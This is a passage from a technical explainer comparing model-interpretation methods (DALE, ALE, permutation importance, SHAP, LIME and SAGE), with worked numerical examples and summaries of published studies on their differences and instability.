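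ĝ_DALE(x) = Δx Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂x₁,

where xᵢ is now the whole observation, with nothing altered. In the worked example the derivative is x₂ and the width is 1, so DALE also gives interval averages of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

The gain in speed comes from automatic differentiation, the technique that deep-learning software uses to train neural networks. One pass through the data gives the derivatives for all features, whereas standard ALE needs 2n predictions for each feature. Gkolemis and colleagues timed both methods on the bicycle data with a larger network. For one feature, DALE took 1.17 seconds and standard ALE took 0.85. For all 11 features, DALE took 1.39 seconds and standard ALE took 10.9. With 100,000 simulated observations, 100 features and a six-layer network, standard ALE took 15 minutes and DALE took a few seconds. The analyst can also reuse the derivatives to redraw the curve with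 different intervals, which takes almost no extra computation.

DALE also has an advantage when intervals are wide, because it never moves an observation. Gkolemis and colleagues demonstrated this with the hour of the day, the feature with the sharpest peaks in the bicycle data. They used the 200-interval curve as the reference and measured how far curves with fewer intervals differed from it. The error in the table is the mean squared difference divided by the variance of the reference curve, so a perfect match has an error of 0 and a flat line through the average would have an error of 1.

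| Number of intervals | Error of standard ALE | Error of DALE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The paper attributes the errors of standard ALE to predictions on inputs outside the data. The hour takes only whole values in the records, and the edges of the intervals mostly fall between them, so the network has to make predictions for times absent from its training data. For the other features, which have smoother effects, using fewer intervals made little difference to either method.

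Gkolemis and colleagues found a larger gap in a simulation using a function designed to change abruptly just outside the data. With five intervals, the error was 0.78 for standard ALE and below 0.1 for DALE. With 50 intervals, both methods gave the same inaccurate, noisy curve because each interval had too few observations.

DALE can't explain a decision tree or a random forest. The derivative is zero inside a leaf and doesn't exist at the boundary, so DALE would draw a flat line whatever the forest had learned. Standard ALE captures the jumps in prediction between leaves because its two predictions can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. For a smooth model whose derivatives are unavailable, the analyst could approximate them from small differences in predictions, but then DALE would no longer be faster.

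DALE also does not recover additive effects exactly. For f = x₁², the prediction rises by 1 between 0 and 1, and the standard estimator returns 1 from any observation in that interval. With observations at 0.4 and 0.8, the derivatives are 0.8 and 1.6, so DALE returns their average, 1.2. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased if the model is linear in the feature within each interval, and they acknowledge that wide intervals or a strongly curved function can introduce bias. *RHALE*, a follow-up by Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), keeps the derivatives but varies the interval widths with the data.

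### Categorical features

ALE measures changes between neighbouring values, so a feature's values must be in some order. Some categorical features have a natural order, like the four grades of weather in the bicycle data, which run from good to bad. Many others, such as a patient's blood group or a customer's region, have none, so someone has to choose an order before computing ALE. A feature with two categories does not need this choice, since there is only one difference to measure.

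The order chosen for the categories does not affect the result in an additive model, because the differences between categories add up to the same totals in any order. It does matter when the model has interactions. Suppose observations in categories A, B and C have x₂ values of 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts 0 for A, x₂ for B and 3x₂ for C. With one interval per category, the estimator compares each observation's prediction in its own category with the prediction it would get in the preceding category.

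| Order | First step | Second step | Height of B above A | Height of C above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A to B: 1 | B to C: 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B, A, C | B to A: 0 | A to C: 6 | 0 | 6 |

Apley and Zhu order the categories to keep extrapolation low. They measure how much each pair of categories differs on the other features, because moving an observation from one category to the next requires less extrapolation when the two contain similar observations. For a numerical feature, the measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two categories' cumulative distributions. They add up the distances over all the other features and apply multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into positions. The first coordinate gives the order. In their illustration with eight categories, going alphabetically from D to E would require predictions far outside the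 data, and the new order avoids most of this extrapolation.

The order therefore depends on both the dataset and the model, and adding observations could rearrange the plot. Apley and Zhu report that their ordering works well in practice, and they include it in their software. Seldon, however, warns in its documentation that ALE has no consistent formulation for categorical variables, calls any results for them misleading, and suggests leaving those columns out. If an analyst plots a categorical feature anyway, only the heights of the categories are informative, because the slope between two categories depends on where the ordering placed them.

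## How do permutation importance, SHAP and LIME arrive at their numbers?

Permutation importance, SHAP and LIME start from the same material as ALE: a trained model and a table of data. They change the data in different ways and compare the new predictions with different things, so their numbers for one feature can disagree even in sign. A small model makes the differences easy to work out by hand:

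f = 2x₁ + 3x₂².

The two features are independent, and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average prediction is 1, because 2x₁ averages 0 and 3x₂² averages 1. For the observation (0.5, 0.2), the prediction is 1 + 0.12 = 1.12.

ALE recovers both parts of this additive model as the centred curves 2x₁ and 3x₂² − 1. The first is a straight line with a slope of 2. The second is a U with its lowest point, −1, at x₂ = 0, so raising x₂ lowers the prediction when x₂ is negative and raises it when x₂ is positive.

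### Permutation importance

In Breiman's original version of permutation importance for random forests, each tree trains on a random sample of the observations, and the remaining observations can serve as its test data. As Gregorutti and colleagues describe it, the method computes each tree's squared error on its test data, shuffles one feature's values among those observations, recomputes the error, and averages the increase over all the trees.

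Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any model and any loss function L. With Y as the true outcome, X₁ as the feature of interest and X₂ as all the others, they compare

e_orig = E[L(f(X₁, X₂), Y)] with e_switch = E[L(f(X₁′, X₂), Y)],

where X₁′ comes from a different observation. Their score, model reliance, is the ratio e_switch/e_orig. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. Breiman's version uses the difference, e_switch − e_orig. Casalicchio and colleagues note that the ratio may be easier to compare between models but becomes unstable when the original error is close to zero.

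If the example model predicts its outcome exactly, the original squared error is zero and the ratio is undefined. The difference for each feature is twice the variance of its part of the model, which is 2 × 4/3 = 2.67 for x₁ and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for x₂. Adding unpredictable noise to the outcome leaves these differences unchanged, but the ratios are then 3.67 and 2.6 if the noise has a variance of 1, and 27.7 and 17 if it has a variance of 0.1.

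A single shuffle gives a slightly random importance score. Pairing each observation with the feature value from every other observation removes the randomness, but takes 999,000 predictions for 1,000 observations. Averaging over ten shuffles takes 10,000 predictions and is usually a sensible compromise.

The scores of 2.67 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂ show that scrambling x₁ raises this model's squared error more than scrambling x₂ does. They don't describe the observation (0.5, 0.2) in particular. They also aren't shares of the model's accuracy, because they add up to 4.27, while a model that always predicted the average would have an error of only 2.13.

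Even the ranking depends on how the analyst removes the feature's information. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe a variant that replaces every value of a feature with its mean instead of shuffling the values. In the example, this raises the error by 1.33 for x₁ and by 1.8 for x₂, which reverses their order. The increase is larger for x₂ because its mean is 0, and at that value it contributes 0 to the model's prediction, far below its average contribution of 1.

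Permutation importance is also a weaker guide to the link between a feature and the outcome than many users expect. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a feature can have positive importance when it is unrelated to the outcome on its own, and zero importance when it is related. For example, if an outcome equals 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome. Both still have positive importance in a perfect model, because shuffling either one makes half the predictions wrong. A different feature may affect only how widely the outcome varies around its average. The model with the smallest squared error ignores such a feature, so the feature's importance is zero even though it would help forecast the uncertainty.

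The score can also be negative. If a model predicts x when the outcome is −x, with x again spread evenly between −1 and 1, shuffling x lowers the model's squared error from 1.33 to 0.67. Fisher and colleagues point out that such a model does worse with the feature than with a random guess at its value.

These numbers all describe one trained model, and another model with nearly the same accuracy may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest reliance on each feature among models of a given type that predict about equally well. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. They couldn't inspect COMPAS itself, so they studied models that approximated its scores and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not its dominant factors.

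### SHAP

SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Several researchers had already applied the rule to features before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. It needs a value for every subset S of the features, and Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction given only the observation's values for those features:

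v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

To estimate it, software usually keeps the observation's values for the features in S and fills in the others from a set of background rows, whether or not the combination is realistic. This shortcut changes the answer when features are correlated, but not in the example, where they are independent.

| Features with known values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
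| x₁ = 0.5 | 2 |
| x₂ = 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 1.12 |

Learning x₁ first moves the average prediction from 1 to 2, a change of 1.0, and then learning x₂ moves it to 1.12, a change of −0.88. Learning x₂ first moves it from 1 to 0.12, again a change of −0.88, and x₁ then adds 1.0. The SHAP value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders, so x₁ gets 1.0 and x₂ gets −0.88. For M features, the formula is

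φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S without feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The order matters when features interact. If the model were f = x₁x₂, knowing either feature alone would leave the average prediction at 0, and knowing both would raise it to 0.1. Whichever feature came second would get the whole 0.1, so averaging the two orders would give each feature 0.05. The equal split is a rule for sharing credit, and the output doesn't show that the 0.05 came from an interaction.

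SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In the example, the values 1.0 and −0.88 add up to 0.12, which is the prediction of 1.12 minus the average of 1. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that Shapley's rule is the only additive way of dividing a prediction that has this property and two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the explained input gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every subset as before, its SHAP value can't fall. The proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't determine how to fill in the unknown features.

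With 20 features there are over a million subsets, too many to evaluate for most models. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates all the SHAP values together with a weighted linear regression. A subset of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for subsets of one or three features and 0.125 for subsets of two. Very small and very large subsets count most because they show a feature's contribution nearly alone or on top of nearly everything else. For a linear model with independent features, no sampling is necessary, since the SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean.

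Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature to get one score per feature for the whole dataset. Without the absolute values, the average would be zero for both features in the example. With them, x₁ scores 1.0 and x₂ scores 0.77. The features rank in the same order as under permutation importance, but the gap is smaller. The calculation never uses the true outcomes, as Ewald and colleagues note, so the scores would be the same even if the model's predictions were worthless.

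### Why the SHAP value of x₂ is negative

At x₂ = 0.2, a small increase in x₂ raises the prediction, but the SHAP value is −0.88. It is negative because SHAP compares x₂ = 0.2 with the values of x₂ across the data, not with nearby values. The term 3x₂² contributes 0.12 to this prediction and 1 to the average prediction, and the SHAP value is the difference, 0.12 − 1.

| x₂ | Contribution 3x₂² | SHAP value | Slope |
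|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −4.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.12 | −0.88 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | −0.88 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 4.2 |

The SHAP value and the slope occur in all four combinations of signs, so the sign of a SHAP value doesn't show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the prediction. At x₂ = 0.577, the slope is 3.46, but the SHAP value is zero because the contribution there equals the average contribution.

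If f were a credit score, a lender could correctly tell the applicant at (0.5, 0.2) that their x₂ lowers the score compared with the average applicant. This does not mean that a smaller x₂ would raise the score, since reducing x₂ from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower it from 1.12 to 1.03.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME approximates the model near one observation with a much simpler model, called the surrogate, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. It works in four steps.

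1. Generate many artificial observations by changing the feature values.
2. Get the model's prediction for each one.
3. Give each artificial observation a weight that falls with its distance from the observation of interest.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the predictions.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z is an artificial observation, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. A common weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the distance and ν is the kernel width. A larger ν lets more distant points influence the fit.

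Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME with text and images in mind. For these, LIME creates an artificial observation by removing some words from the document or greying out some patches of the picture. In one of their examples, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, LIME put large weights on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This revealed a flaw in the dataset that was not apparent from the accuracy. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

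For numerical features and a very narrow kernel, the regression approximates the model's slope at the observation. In the example, the slopes are 2 for x₁ and 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 for x₂, so raising x₂ by 0.01 would raise this prediction by about 0.012. The slopes needn't add up to the prediction or to its distance from the average, and they don't measure the size of a feature's effect over its whole range.

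The two slopes can't be compared directly, because one is per year of age and the other is per dollar of income. The software can instead report slopes per standard deviation, as Patel (2026) does in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. In the example, these would be 1.15 and 0.69.

### How the kernel width changes the answer

The slope of 1.2 holds only for a very narrow kernel. Suppose LIME draws its artificial observations from a normal distribution with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the data. After weighting, their centre lies between the mean and the explained value ξ, at

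(ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²),

an expression that appears in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a theoretical analysis of LIME. As ν grows, the centre moves away from the observation towards the average of the data. For 3x₂², the slope of the best-fitting line is six times the centre, so it shrinks from 1.2 towards zero. The table measures ν in standard deviations of the data and also gives the fit of the surrogate as R², the share of the weighted variation in the predictions that it reproduces.

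| Kernel width | LIME slope for x₁ | LIME slope for x₂ | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1.22 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The slope for x₁ doesn't depend on the kernel width, because the model is linear in x₁, but the slope for x₂ does. Many users leave this width at its default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default as √(0.75d) for d features, which is 1.22 in the example, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75√d, or 1.06. At either width, the slope for x₂ is roughly half its value at the observation.

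A very narrow kernel gives almost no weight to most of the artificial observations. With a width of 0.1 and two features, 5,000 of them have the same total weight as about 32 located exactly at the observation being explained. With ten features, almost no weight would remain, and the regression would be fitting noise. LIME's default width therefore increases with the number of features, which makes the explanation less local.

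There is no agreed way to choose the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists three choices that strongly affect LIME's results: the distribution of the artificial observations, the definition of distance, and the width. A low R² indicates that a line doesn't describe the model well at the chosen width. In Patel's study of a random forest that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the median R² was 0.545, so a typical surrogate failed to explain nearly half the local variation in the forest's predictions.

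### LIME's default for tabular data

By default, LIME for tabular data divides each numerical feature into four bins at its quartiles. It then fits the surrogate to a yes-or-no variable for each feature, which records whether an artificial observation falls into the same bin as the observation being explained, so the coefficients are not slopes. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the limit of these coefficients as the number of artificial observations grows. For an additive model, the limit is the feature's average contribution inside the observation's own bin minus its average contribution in the other three bins, and it doesn't depend on the kernel width.

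The value x₂ = 0.2 lies in the bin from 0 to 0.5, where 3x₂² averages 0.25. The average over the other three bins is 1.25, so the coefficient is 0.25 − 1.25 = −1.0. For the same model and observation, default LIME thus gives x₂ a negative number and slope-based LIME gives it a positive one. The binned coefficient compares the observation with the rest of the data, much as SHAP does.

The coefficient for x₁ can depend heavily on where a bin's edge falls. The value 0.5 lies exactly on the upper quartile. In a real sample, the estimated quartile would fall slightly above 0.5, giving a coefficient of 0.67, or slightly below, giving 2.0. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, in general, explanations hardly change while an observation moves within its bins but can change completely when it crosses an edge.

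They also found that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that for linear models the coefficients are proportional to the model's own. But the factor of proportionality depends on the bin and can be negative. For models that aren't additive, the coefficients again depend on the kernel width, and at certain widths a coefficient can be zero even though the model uses the feature.

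### The same feature at two observations

The methods differ in practice when someone wants to know how much the prediction would change if x₂ rose from 0.2 to 0.7. The prediction would rise by 3 × (0.49 − 0.04) = 1.35.

| Method | Number for x₂ at 0.2 | Number for x₂ at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ALE curve | −0.88 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | −0.88 | 0.47 |
| LIME, narrow kernel | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| LIME, default bins | −1.0 | 1.0 |
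| Permutation importance | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An ALE plot shows the heights at both x₂ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7, and subtracting them gives the correct rise of 1.35. SHAP values give the same rise, but only if the analyst explains a second observation at x₂ = 0.7. This match with ALE depends on the model being additive and its features independent. Multiplying the LIME slope at 0.2 by the distance of 0.5 gives a rise of only 0.6, because the curve steepens between the two points. Permutation importance gives a single value for the whole dataset, so it can't be used to calculate the rise.

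### Running the same explanation twice

SHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so a second run on the same model and observation can give different numbers. In the example, calculating the SHAP values requires only each feature's average contribution over the background rows. With 100 randomly chosen rows, the SHAP values would typically vary by about 0.12 for x₁ and 0.09 for x₂. These errors are small relative to the values themselves, 1.0 and −0.88, but large enough to rank x₂ above x₁ in about one run out of five.

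Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They ran SHAP five times per observation with 100 background rows, on four datasets and several types of model. The SHAP values varied little between runs, but the feature rankings often changed. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. In one loan refusal, the top three features in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while in the second they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

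On the borrower data, explanations sometimes varied more for near-certain predictions than for borderline ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the SHAP values in such cases are small and close together, so slight changes can reorder them.

A popular remedy is to replace the background rows with a few cluster centres. Repeated runs then agree much more closely, but the change of background also changes the SHAP values. If the background in the example consisted of the single centre (0, 0), the SHAP value of x₂ would be 0.12 instead of −0.88. In the borrower data, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features from cluster centres and from randomly chosen rows with those from the full background. They counted how often the difference exceeded a threshold based on randomly perturbed rankings. For a decision tree, it did so in 89 per cent of comparisons with cluster centres and 6 per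 cent with randomly chosen rows.

LIME appears to be noisier than SHAP, at least with typical settings. Patel explained the same 120 predictions repeatedly with both methods and found that age's share of the explanation changed about five times as much between runs with LIME. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP, and for both methods the top three features were usually the same. However, SHAP used up to 60,000 model evaluations per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. Sampling error falls roughly with the square root of the number of evaluations, so the extra evaluations could account for a factor of about 3.5.

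SHAP was more sensitive than LIME to a change in how the data recorded age. When Patel grouped ages into three equally wide bands before passing them to the same forest, the predicted class changed for only 5.8 per cent of people. For 94 per cent, the predicted class stayed the same but the SHAP value of age changed by more than it normally would between reruns. Patel doesn't treat this as a fault in SHAP, since the forest received different inputs, but the result means that stable predictions are weak evidence of stable explanations.

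Retraining the model adds another source of variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that 23 per cent of feature pairs had no stable order across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Hwang and colleagues found that on their smaller datasets retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, and on the larger ones it generally caused less.

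Drawing more samples reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't settle which kernel width or background data to use. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey dozens of modified versions of LIME and warn that their goals conflict, since making explanations more local can make them slower to compute. For SHAP, Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs instead of a single ranking. *RoSHAP* (2026) includes this spread in its score by resampling the data many times and favouring features with large, stable SHAP values. Repeated runs can take a long time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' configurations, a single run over 9,000 observations took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

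## Are SHAP and LIME importance methods or effect methods?

Researchers disagree about whether SHAP and LIME are importance methods or effect methods because they define importance differently. Some reserve the word for a feature's contribution to the model's accuracy, and they count SHAP as an effect method because it never uses the true outcomes. Others use the word for any measure of how strongly the predictions depend on a feature, including SHAP. Most classifications that put LIME in either category call it an effect method.

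### Where researchers draw the line

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP to assign each feature "an importance value for a particular prediction". A year later, Casalicchio and colleagues listed SHAP values, partial dependence plots and ICE plots as effect methods. They acknowledged in a footnote that other researchers also use "feature importance" for methods that work only with predictions, but said they would classify those as effect methods.

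Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl soon widened their definition of feature importance in a paper led by Christian Scholbeck, *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (2019). The paper still lists Shapley values as an effect method, together with ALE and LIME, but its importance measures now include scores based on the variance of an effect curve, which require no true outcomes.

Molnar and colleagues distinguish between importance and effect methods only for global explanations. They place Shapley values among the methods for individual predictions and LIME among surrogate models, so they classify neither as an importance method or an effect method. Liu and Yu (2026), in their guide for social scientists, *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify SHAP as an importance method and LIME as an effect method.

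| Source | What an importance method measures | Where SHAP belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and Lee, 2017 | Contribution to one prediction | Importance |
| Casalicchio and colleagues, 2018 | Contribution to predictive performance | Effect |
| Scholbeck and colleagues, 2019 | Variance of an effect, or change in error | Effect |
| Molnar and colleagues, 2020 | Relevance for the predictions, as a global ranking | Neither |
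| Zhu and Apley, 2025 | How strongly predictions depend on the feature | Importance, when aggregated over the data |
| Liu and Yu, 2026 | Contribution to the predicted outcomes | Importance |

Part of the disagreement arises because people don't specify which SHAP output they mean. A single SHAP value has a sign and the units of the prediction, like a height on an effect curve. The mean absolute SHAP value has no sign and measures importance in the broad sense.

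Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, classify explanations more precisely, by what they depend on. Single-value global methods, such as permutation importance, give each feature one number for the whole model. Global methods, such as ALE and partial dependence, give each feature a function of its own value. Local methods, such as SHAP, give each feature a number that may depend on all the observation's values. Two people of the same age therefore have the same ALE value for age but can have different SHAP values for it.

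### Four shared steps

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that both families follow the general model-agnostic procedure from the first section. They call its steps sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. Methods differ mostly in the intervention and aggregation steps.

| Method | Intervention | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Set the feature to one value in every row | Average the predictions at each value |
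| ALE | Set the feature to both edges of the row's own interval | Average the differences in each interval, then add them up |
| SHAP | Fill in the unknown features from other rows | Average the changes in prediction over all orders |
| LIME | Create artificial observations | Fit a weighted linear model |
| Permutation importance | Shuffle the feature | Compute the error and subtract the original error |

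LIME fits this scheme less neatly than the other methods because its last step trains a new model. Scholbeck and colleagues count this training as aggregation because it condenses the predictions into a function.

Summarizing an effect curve in a single number, such as its standard deviation, turns it into an importance score. In the example from the previous section, f = 2x₁ + 3x₂² with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the partial dependence curves have standard deviations of 1.15 for x₁ and 0.89 for x₂, so x₁ ranks above x₂ on this variance-based measure.

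Importance can also be plotted as a curve. Casalicchio and colleagues propose partial importance plots, which show how much the model's error rises on average when the analyst sets a feature to a given value in every row. If the example model predicts its outcome exactly, setting x₁ to v raises the squared error by 4v² + 4/3. This curve is a U that falls from 5.33 at either end to 1.33 in the middle, and its average over the data is 2.67, the permutation importance of x₁. The U shows which replacement values raise the error most. It is not an effect curve, because the effect of x₁ on the prediction is a straight line.

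### Importance for predictions or for accuracy

Shapley's rule can divide a model's accuracy as well as its predictions. Covert and colleagues do this with Shapley additive global importance (SAGE), which defines a feature's importance as the predictive power it contributes. The value of a subset S of the features is the reduction in expected loss from knowing them,

v(S) = E[L(f_∅, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)],

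where f_S is the average prediction given the features in S and f_∅ is the average prediction given none.

In the example, always predicting the average gives a squared error of 2.13. Knowing x₁ reduces this error by 1.33 and knowing x₂ reduces it by 0.8, in either order, so these are the SAGE values. They add up to 2.13, the model's whole improvement over the average prediction. The permutation scores of 2.67 and 1.6 are twice as large because shuffling gives the model a wrong value of the feature, while SAGE averages the model's predictions over the feature's possible values.

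SAGE values are also the average, over all observations, of SHAP values computed for the loss. At the observation (0.5, 0.2), where the prediction is 1.12, the ordinary SHAP values are 1.0 and −0.88. If the true outcome is also 1.12, the loss-based values are only 0.12 and −0.11. The features have large but opposite effects on this prediction, and the average prediction of 1 was already close to the outcome, so knowing the features reduces the squared error by only 0.014.

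The two kinds of score can differ greatly. In the first section's example, the model predicts f = x, but the outcome is noise unrelated to x. The mean absolute SHAP value of x is 0.5. If the noise averages zero, the SAGE value of x is −0.33, because the model would be more accurate if it always predicted zero.

### When SHAP and ALE draw the same curve

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per observation, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For an additive model, the dots lie exactly on the centred ALE curve if the software uses marginal sampling, which fills in unknown features regardless of the known features' values.

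To see why, take the model f(x) = β₀ + Σₖ fₖ(xₖ). With marginal sampling, the average prediction given the features in S is

v(S) = β₀ + Σ_{k in S} fₖ(xₖ) + Σ_{k not in S} E[fₖ(Xₖ)].

Adding feature j to S replaces E[f_j(X_j)] with f_j(x_j) and leaves every other term alone. The change is the same for every S, so averaging over the orders gives

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)].

Partial dependence and ALE both recover f_j up to a constant. Centring them to average zero over the same data gives this expression again, so all three methods produce the same curve.

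Correlation between the features doesn't matter here, because each average in v(S) involves only one feature. It would matter with conditional sampling, which fills in only values that plausibly occur with the known ones. Learning x_j would then also change the expected contributions of the features correlated with it.

*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proved the match between SHAP and partial dependence for boosted trees, and illustrated it with 82,017 synthetic insurance claims from injured workers. The paper's first model used single-split trees, which cannot learn interactions. Its SHAP dots ran parallel to the partial dependence curves, and both showed that being female raised the logarithm of the expected claim by about 0.32, which raises the expected claim by 38 per cent. The match holds only on the logarithmic scale, where the model is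 additive.

The second model allowed interactions among eight of the ten features. The dots for the other two still followed their partial dependence curves, while those for the interacting features scattered vertically.

### What interactions change

The vertical scatter appears because SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved. Hiabu and colleagues split the model into main effects and interactions and prove that a SHAP value computed with marginal sampling contains the feature's whole main effect, half of each two-way interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Partial dependence contains only the main effect and a constant.

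For the model f = x₁x₂, with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the SHAP value of x₁ is ½(x₁x₂ − ρ). Its partial dependence is zero everywhere and its ALE curve is ½ρ(x₁² − 1), as derived earlier. The following numbers are for three observations at x₁ = 2, with ρ = 0.5.

| Value of x₂ | SHAP value of x₁ | Centred ALE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
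| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

According to *midr*, a SHAP dependence plot needs some smoothing before it can serve as an estimate of a main effect. In this example, a line through the average height of the dots at each x₁ would match the ALE curve because the average of x₂ happens to rise in proportion to x₁. If it rose along a curve, the smoothed SHAP line and the ALE curve would differ.

Interactions also change the slopes in a SHAP dependence plot. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, simulated an outcome in which x₁ had a slope of 3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. The individual ICE lines of their neural network showed roughly these slopes. In the SHAP dependence plot, the slopes were half as steep because x₃ received the other half of the interaction. Anyone who used that plot to predict the effect of changing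 x₁ would underestimate it by half.

Dividing the data can restore the agreement. Herbinger and colleagues' algorithm, GADGET, searches for regions in which a feature's local effects are similar. In their simulation, it split the data close to x₃ = 0, which left almost no interaction on either side. When a region has no interactions, SHAP values recalculated within it give the same centred curve as partial dependence.

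A SHAP value can be zero for a feature with a clear effect. Hiabu and colleagues use the model f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features have mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.3. At the observation (1, −0.7), the main effect of x₁ contributes 0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4. These sum to a SHAP value of zero, but raising x₁ by 0.1 would lower the prediction by 0.04.

This cancellation also affects the mean absolute SHAP value, because the method adds the parts before taking absolute values. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part first, which would give x₁ a score of 0.8 at this observation instead of zero.

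*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) calls it a conundrum that additive explanation methods can explain the same model differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) recommends estimating all the main effects and interactions separately instead of relying on partial dependence or SHAP. That would remove the ambiguity, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the order of the interactions. Hiabu and colleagues consider exact calculation feasible only for models built from low-order pieces, such as shallow trees.

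### LIME slopes and the ALE curve

For a smooth model and a very narrow kernel, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the slope of the prediction at one observation. ALE averages the same slopes over observations with similar values of the feature. For example, the slope of f = x₁x₂ in x₁ is x₂. At each of the six observations used earlier to compute an ALE curve for this function, LIME's coefficient for x₁ would therefore be the value of x₂, and ALE averages these values over observations with similar x₁.

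| Interval of x₁ | LIME slopes of the two observations | Average slope | Accumulated curve at the right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 5 |

The last column is the uncentred ALE curve from that example. An analyst could in principle build ALE curves by running LIME on every observation, though DALE computes the slopes directly and much faster.

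The individual slopes contain details that the ALE curve averages away. For example, the last two observations have slopes of 2 and 4, but ALE shows only their average of 3. However, a single slope does not describe the rest of the feature's range. Averaging the slopes over the whole dataset, which gives the average marginal effect, does not solve this. For 3x₂² in the running example, that average is zero because the falling left half of the U cancels the rising right half. ALE avoids this cancellation by averaging only within intervals.

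This correspondence disappears with LIME's usual settings. A wide kernel mixes in slopes from far away, and the default for tabular data compares bins of feature values instead of measuring slopes. For text and images, LIME's coefficients estimate how much the presence of a word or image patch adds to the prediction. In a lecture, Lee (2022) groups LIME with other methods that simulate removing features. When used this way, LIME resembles SHAP more than ALE, and Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of regression with different weights.

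### Ranking first and plotting second

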